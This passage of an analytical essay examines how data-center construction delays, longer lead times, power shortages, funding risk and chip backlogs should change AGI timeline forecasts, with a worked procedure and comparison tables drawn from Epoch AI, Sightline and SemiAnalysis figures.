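The basic formula uses constant growth rates, but several of the models already include a slowdown. The 2025 update of Davidson's model already includes a compute delay of about seven and a half months by the end of 2029, relative to a steady 4× path. The AI Futures Model also includes slower growth.

Cotra's 2020 forecast, by contrast, assumes that physical compute grows 1.87× a year, while actual growth has been about 3.6×. A developer whose compute grew at the actual rate for one year and then stood still for a year would still be on the forecast's path. Adding a year's delay to the original forecast would therefore be a mistake, because hardware is ahead of the schedule it assumed.

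The age of a forecast's inputs also matters. The August 2026 forecasts from AI Futures Project use compute projections from December 2025, so adding the construction delays of 2026 but not that year's bigger budgets corrects the projections in only one direction.

Growth rates measured from past data already include the effect of ordinary delays. Many data centers missed their dates in 2025, yet OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If projects stay about as late as usual, a forecast that extrapolates the trend needs no correction for delays.

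### Longer lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because bigger projects take longer. It defined lead time as the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. A company can rent a few thousand chips with almost no notice. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data center takes one or two years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Each tenfold rise in compute adds about a year of lead time.

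Longer lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will probably fund a tenfold step, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next one. A longer lead time lengthens the wait at each step.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this stock was growing 2.2× a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times. The delay is five years, even though the expansion is less than two tenfold steps, because delays accumulate along the way in this calculation. Average growth falls to about 1.5× a year, so this is a lasting slowdown and the formula for a one-time slip doesn't apply.

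The estimate also refers to a company's total compute, not its largest training run. Epoch AI expected developers to keep increasing training compute 5× a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips.

The effect could be smaller for several reasons. Developers build very large sites in phases, so they can work on several buildings at once. xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, though it had the advantage of converting an existing warehouse. A project of that size typically takes up to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and better measures of AI's economic value might let investors decide sooner. Epoch AI thought a tenfold rise might plausibly add only four months.

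Later data suggest that the slowdown hasn't arrived yet. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, compared with the two to three years assumed in 2025. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a site can start operating long before the whole campus is finished. Spending has also sped up. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud companies is in line with Epoch's earlier projection.

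The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects this growth to pause. It expects no site to be much bigger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then expects the largest site's capacity to return to its trend by early 2028. A forecaster who saw only the pause might add a one-year delay, even though the next few sites would make up for it.

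For these reasons, the five-year figure shouldn't be added to a current AGI forecast. It is more useful as a warning about the 2030s, and forecasts based on slower growth already include at least part of it.

### The reports that half of 2026's capacity could be late

In 2026, news stories reported that up to half of the year's planned data-center capacity would be late, and some said it had been canceled. Many of these stories trace back to one analysis by Sightline Climate, a market-intelligence company. In *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) counted 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts that developers had announced since 2024, totaling 190 gigawatts (GW). At least 16 GW, in about 140 projects, was due to open in 2026. In February, only about 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although such projects usually take 12 to 18 months to build.

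The range of 30% to 50% is a judgment, not a count of late projects. Of the capacity due in 2025, 26% slipped, and developers set later opening dates for a further 10% of projects, so Wang thought a somewhat worse result in 2026 wouldn't be surprising. Wang said in Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) that developers had planned the 2025 projects before the worst shortages of labor and equipment. Sightline had recorded only nine outright cancellations.

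In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, credited the estimate to a firm called Currence. But the 777 projects, 190 GW, 16 GW and 5 GW all match Sightline's February figures, so the article is not a second piece of evidence.

There is some independent evidence of data center delays. Satellite data from the analytics company SynMax suggest that about 40% of US sites due in 2026 are at risk of delay and that major projects will be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies involved deny this. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned capacity may materialize in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers* (2026).

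In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) reject that claim. They report that two hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. They argue that nearly all the capacity described as late belongs to speculative projects that had no realistic chance of opening in 2026. One developer announced a 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW would open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site.

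SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other developers build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, so it has an interest in this dispute. But its numbers don't really contradict Sightline's, because Sightline measures lateness against the dates developers announced, while SemiAnalysis measures it against dates it had already adjusted for expected delays. An AGI forecast based on announced dates therefore needs a large correction, while one based on SemiAnalysis's dates needs almost none.

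Even on Sightline's figures, the world is adding capacity faster than before. A record of nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, and Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat it (*Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). If only half of the 16 GW planned for 2026 opened on time, that would still be 8 GW, about a third more than in 2025.

The average delay depends on both the share of projects that are late and how late they are. If 40% of new capacity opens six months late and the rest opens on time, the average delay is 2.4 months.

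### From late buildings to frontier training

A 2.4-month slip in the world's new capacity doesn't have to slow the leading AI companies by 2.4 months. Wang found the most delays among smaller and newer companies. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) cites an estimate that first-time developers are building almost half of the US pipeline by capacity. The leading AI companies, however, get much of their compute from experienced cloud companies.

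Leading developers can also take a larger share of existing compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the top five developers used less than half. When Anthropic needed more compute in 2026, it rented all of Colossus 1 from xAI, a competitor. But their share can't keep growing indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with a combined 20% share and grow their compute a third faster than the world does reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, a worldwide delay would affect them almost fully.

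Building a site in phases reduces the effect of finishing it late. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had the equivalent of about 130,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2025, 250,000 by December and 510,000 in May 2026. If the last building is late, OpenAI can still use the others. Companies can also replace old chips with new ones in buildings that already have power.

Some long delays do affect frontier AI developers, though. The campus Oracle is developing for OpenAI in New Mexico was supposed to start operating at the end of 2026. The project first failed to get permits for its gas turbines in time. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, but these need a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let the pipeline cross public land. SemiAnalysis now expects no power there until 2029. The effect on a forecast depends on how much of OpenAI's planned compute the campus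 represents and whether OpenAI can replace it.

A general power shortage would be harder to avoid. Bryant reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that US developers will be short of about a third of the electricity needed to run the chips they are likely to buy through 2028. If a third of the chips stayed off, working compute would be two-thirds of the planned amount. With the world's AI compute growing about 3× a year, that would be a delay of roughly four and a half months.

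### A procedure

1. **Identify the input that slips.** A late chip factory affects everyone. A late building affects one developer, which may be able to rent chips elsewhere. Convert the news into months of lost growth in training and experiment compute at the leading developers.
2. **Check the baseline.** Find the compute path inside the forecast and count only the shortfall against that path.
3. **Choose a pass-through.** The evidence on algorithmic progress supports 0.6 to 0.9. The AI Futures Model gives about 0.5 for a two-year delay that starts a year before the milestone, so 0.5 to 0.9 is a reasonable range.
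4. **Shift the whole distribution.** Apply the delay to every date in the forecast that comes after the slip begins.

A delay should be measured against the forecast's baseline. Suppose a forecast has compute growing 3× a year, or ninefold in two years, and new evidence suggests it will grow only sixfold in that time. Compute would then fall short by a factor of 1.5, which takes about 4.4 months to make up at 3× a year. The delay to add to the forecast is therefore about 4.4 months, even if the news was about buildings opening a year late.

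Delays of a few months are hard to detect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had compute equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of about 1.25 to 2.2 million. The top of that range is 1.75 times the bottom, which is almost five months of growth at 4× a year. Epoch AI's opening dates for the largest sites also have a margin of error of three months either way.

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of no slip, a 40% chance of a one-year slip and a 30% chance of a two-year slip, all measured against the forecast's own compute path. The average slip is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1 year. Multiplying this by the pass-through gives an average shift of 6 to 11 months.

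To shift the distribution, write F(t) for the forecast's original probability of arrival by date t, and p for the pass-through. A one-year slip then moves every date by p years and a two-year slip by 2p, so the new probability is

**0.3 × F(t) + 0.4 × F(t − p) + 0.3 × F(t − 2p)**

Halstead's August forecast for the Automated Coder has enough published points to try this. It gave a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by January 2029 and 60% by January 2030. We assume that the probability rises evenly between those dates and that any delay starts at the beginning of 2027.

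| Pass-through | Shift if hardware slips one year | Shift if it slips two years | Average shift | Chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | – | – | – | 60% |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 55% |
| 0.75 | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months | 51% |
| 0.9 | 10.8 months | 21.6 months | 10.8 months | 49% |

With a pass-through of 0.75, the median moves about 11 months, from January to December 2029. Adding the average shift of nine months to the median would understate the change, because Halstead's probability rises faster before 2029 than after it.

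Any probability that rests on a new idea rather than on more compute may not need to move.

The 30%, 40% and 30% are only for illustration. The evidence from 2026 points to a slip of a few months at the leading developers, not a year. A four-month slip would move a forecast by two to four months.

### When the money runs out

The range of 0.5 to 0.9 assumes that AI companies keep their researchers during the delay. If investors stop paying for hardware, hiring may stop too. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a one-year delay then pushes the forecast back by the full 12 months instead of about 10.

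A funding collapse is a real possibility. According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year and already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Construction delays could also cause funding problems. Bryant describes a $44.6 billion contract that Anthropic may be able to exit if the data-center company Nscale delivers late.

A collapse in investment would probably cause a lasting slowdown rather than a one-time delay. If investors left because AI had disappointed them, that disappointment would be another reason to expect AGI later. A forecaster should adjust for it separately instead of raising the pass-through to include it.

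### When a backlog clears

A shortage of buildings or power can have the opposite effect, because chip factories keep running. If companies store the chips and switch them on when the sites open, they immediately recover part of the loss.

Suppose a developer's compute would have grown from 1 unit to 4 over a year, but it stays at 1 because its new data centers aren't ready. If half of the missing 3 units' worth of chips are in a warehouse when the sites open, its compute jumps to 2.5 units. The plan called for 1.6 times as much, a gap of about four months of growth. With a pass-through of 0.75, the AGI forecast moves by about three months, instead of the nine months implied by a full year's delay, plus perhaps another month for the experiments the developer couldn't run during the year.

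Some chips are always waiting to be installed. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were working if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Three extra months of installation would therefore have cut the world's working AI compute by a quarter, and faster installation later would restore it. The cloud company CoreWeave has cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks.

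But companies may not store many chips. Bryant writes that hyperscalers probably don't want to hold hardware that could become outdated before they can use it, and that Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data center opens. A delay at a chip factory leaves no backlog to release, and if buyers postpone their orders, chipmakers may produce less and no large backlog will build up.

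### How the shift compares with past revisions

Forecasters have often changed their dates by more than a one-year hardware slip would.

| Forecast | Old median or central date | New date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any forecast, with an average slip of one year | – | – | 6 to 11 months later |
| Cotra, transformative AI, 2022 | 2050 | 2040 | 10 years earlier |
| Davidson's model, full automation, 2025 update | 2040 | Late 2028 | About 11 years earlier |
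| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder, April 2026 | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | About 1.5 years earlier |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder, August 2026 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | About 7 months earlier |

Forecasts keep changing quickly. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that AI's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered this much too conservative.

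A single uncertain setting can shift a forecast even more. METR found that changing how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the AI Futures Model's forecast for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, more than 20 times the shift from an average slip of one year.

Comparisons like these need the same kind of date on both sides. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* describes several newspapers comparing the forecasters' old most likely date with a new median. In a skewed forecast the median comes later than the most likely date, so part of the reported change came from comparing two different kinds of date. Adding a hardware delay to a most likely date and then comparing the result with someone else's median would repeat the mistake.

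Using the latest version of a forecast therefore matters more for estimating when AGI will arrive than adjusting the forecast for a hardware delay.
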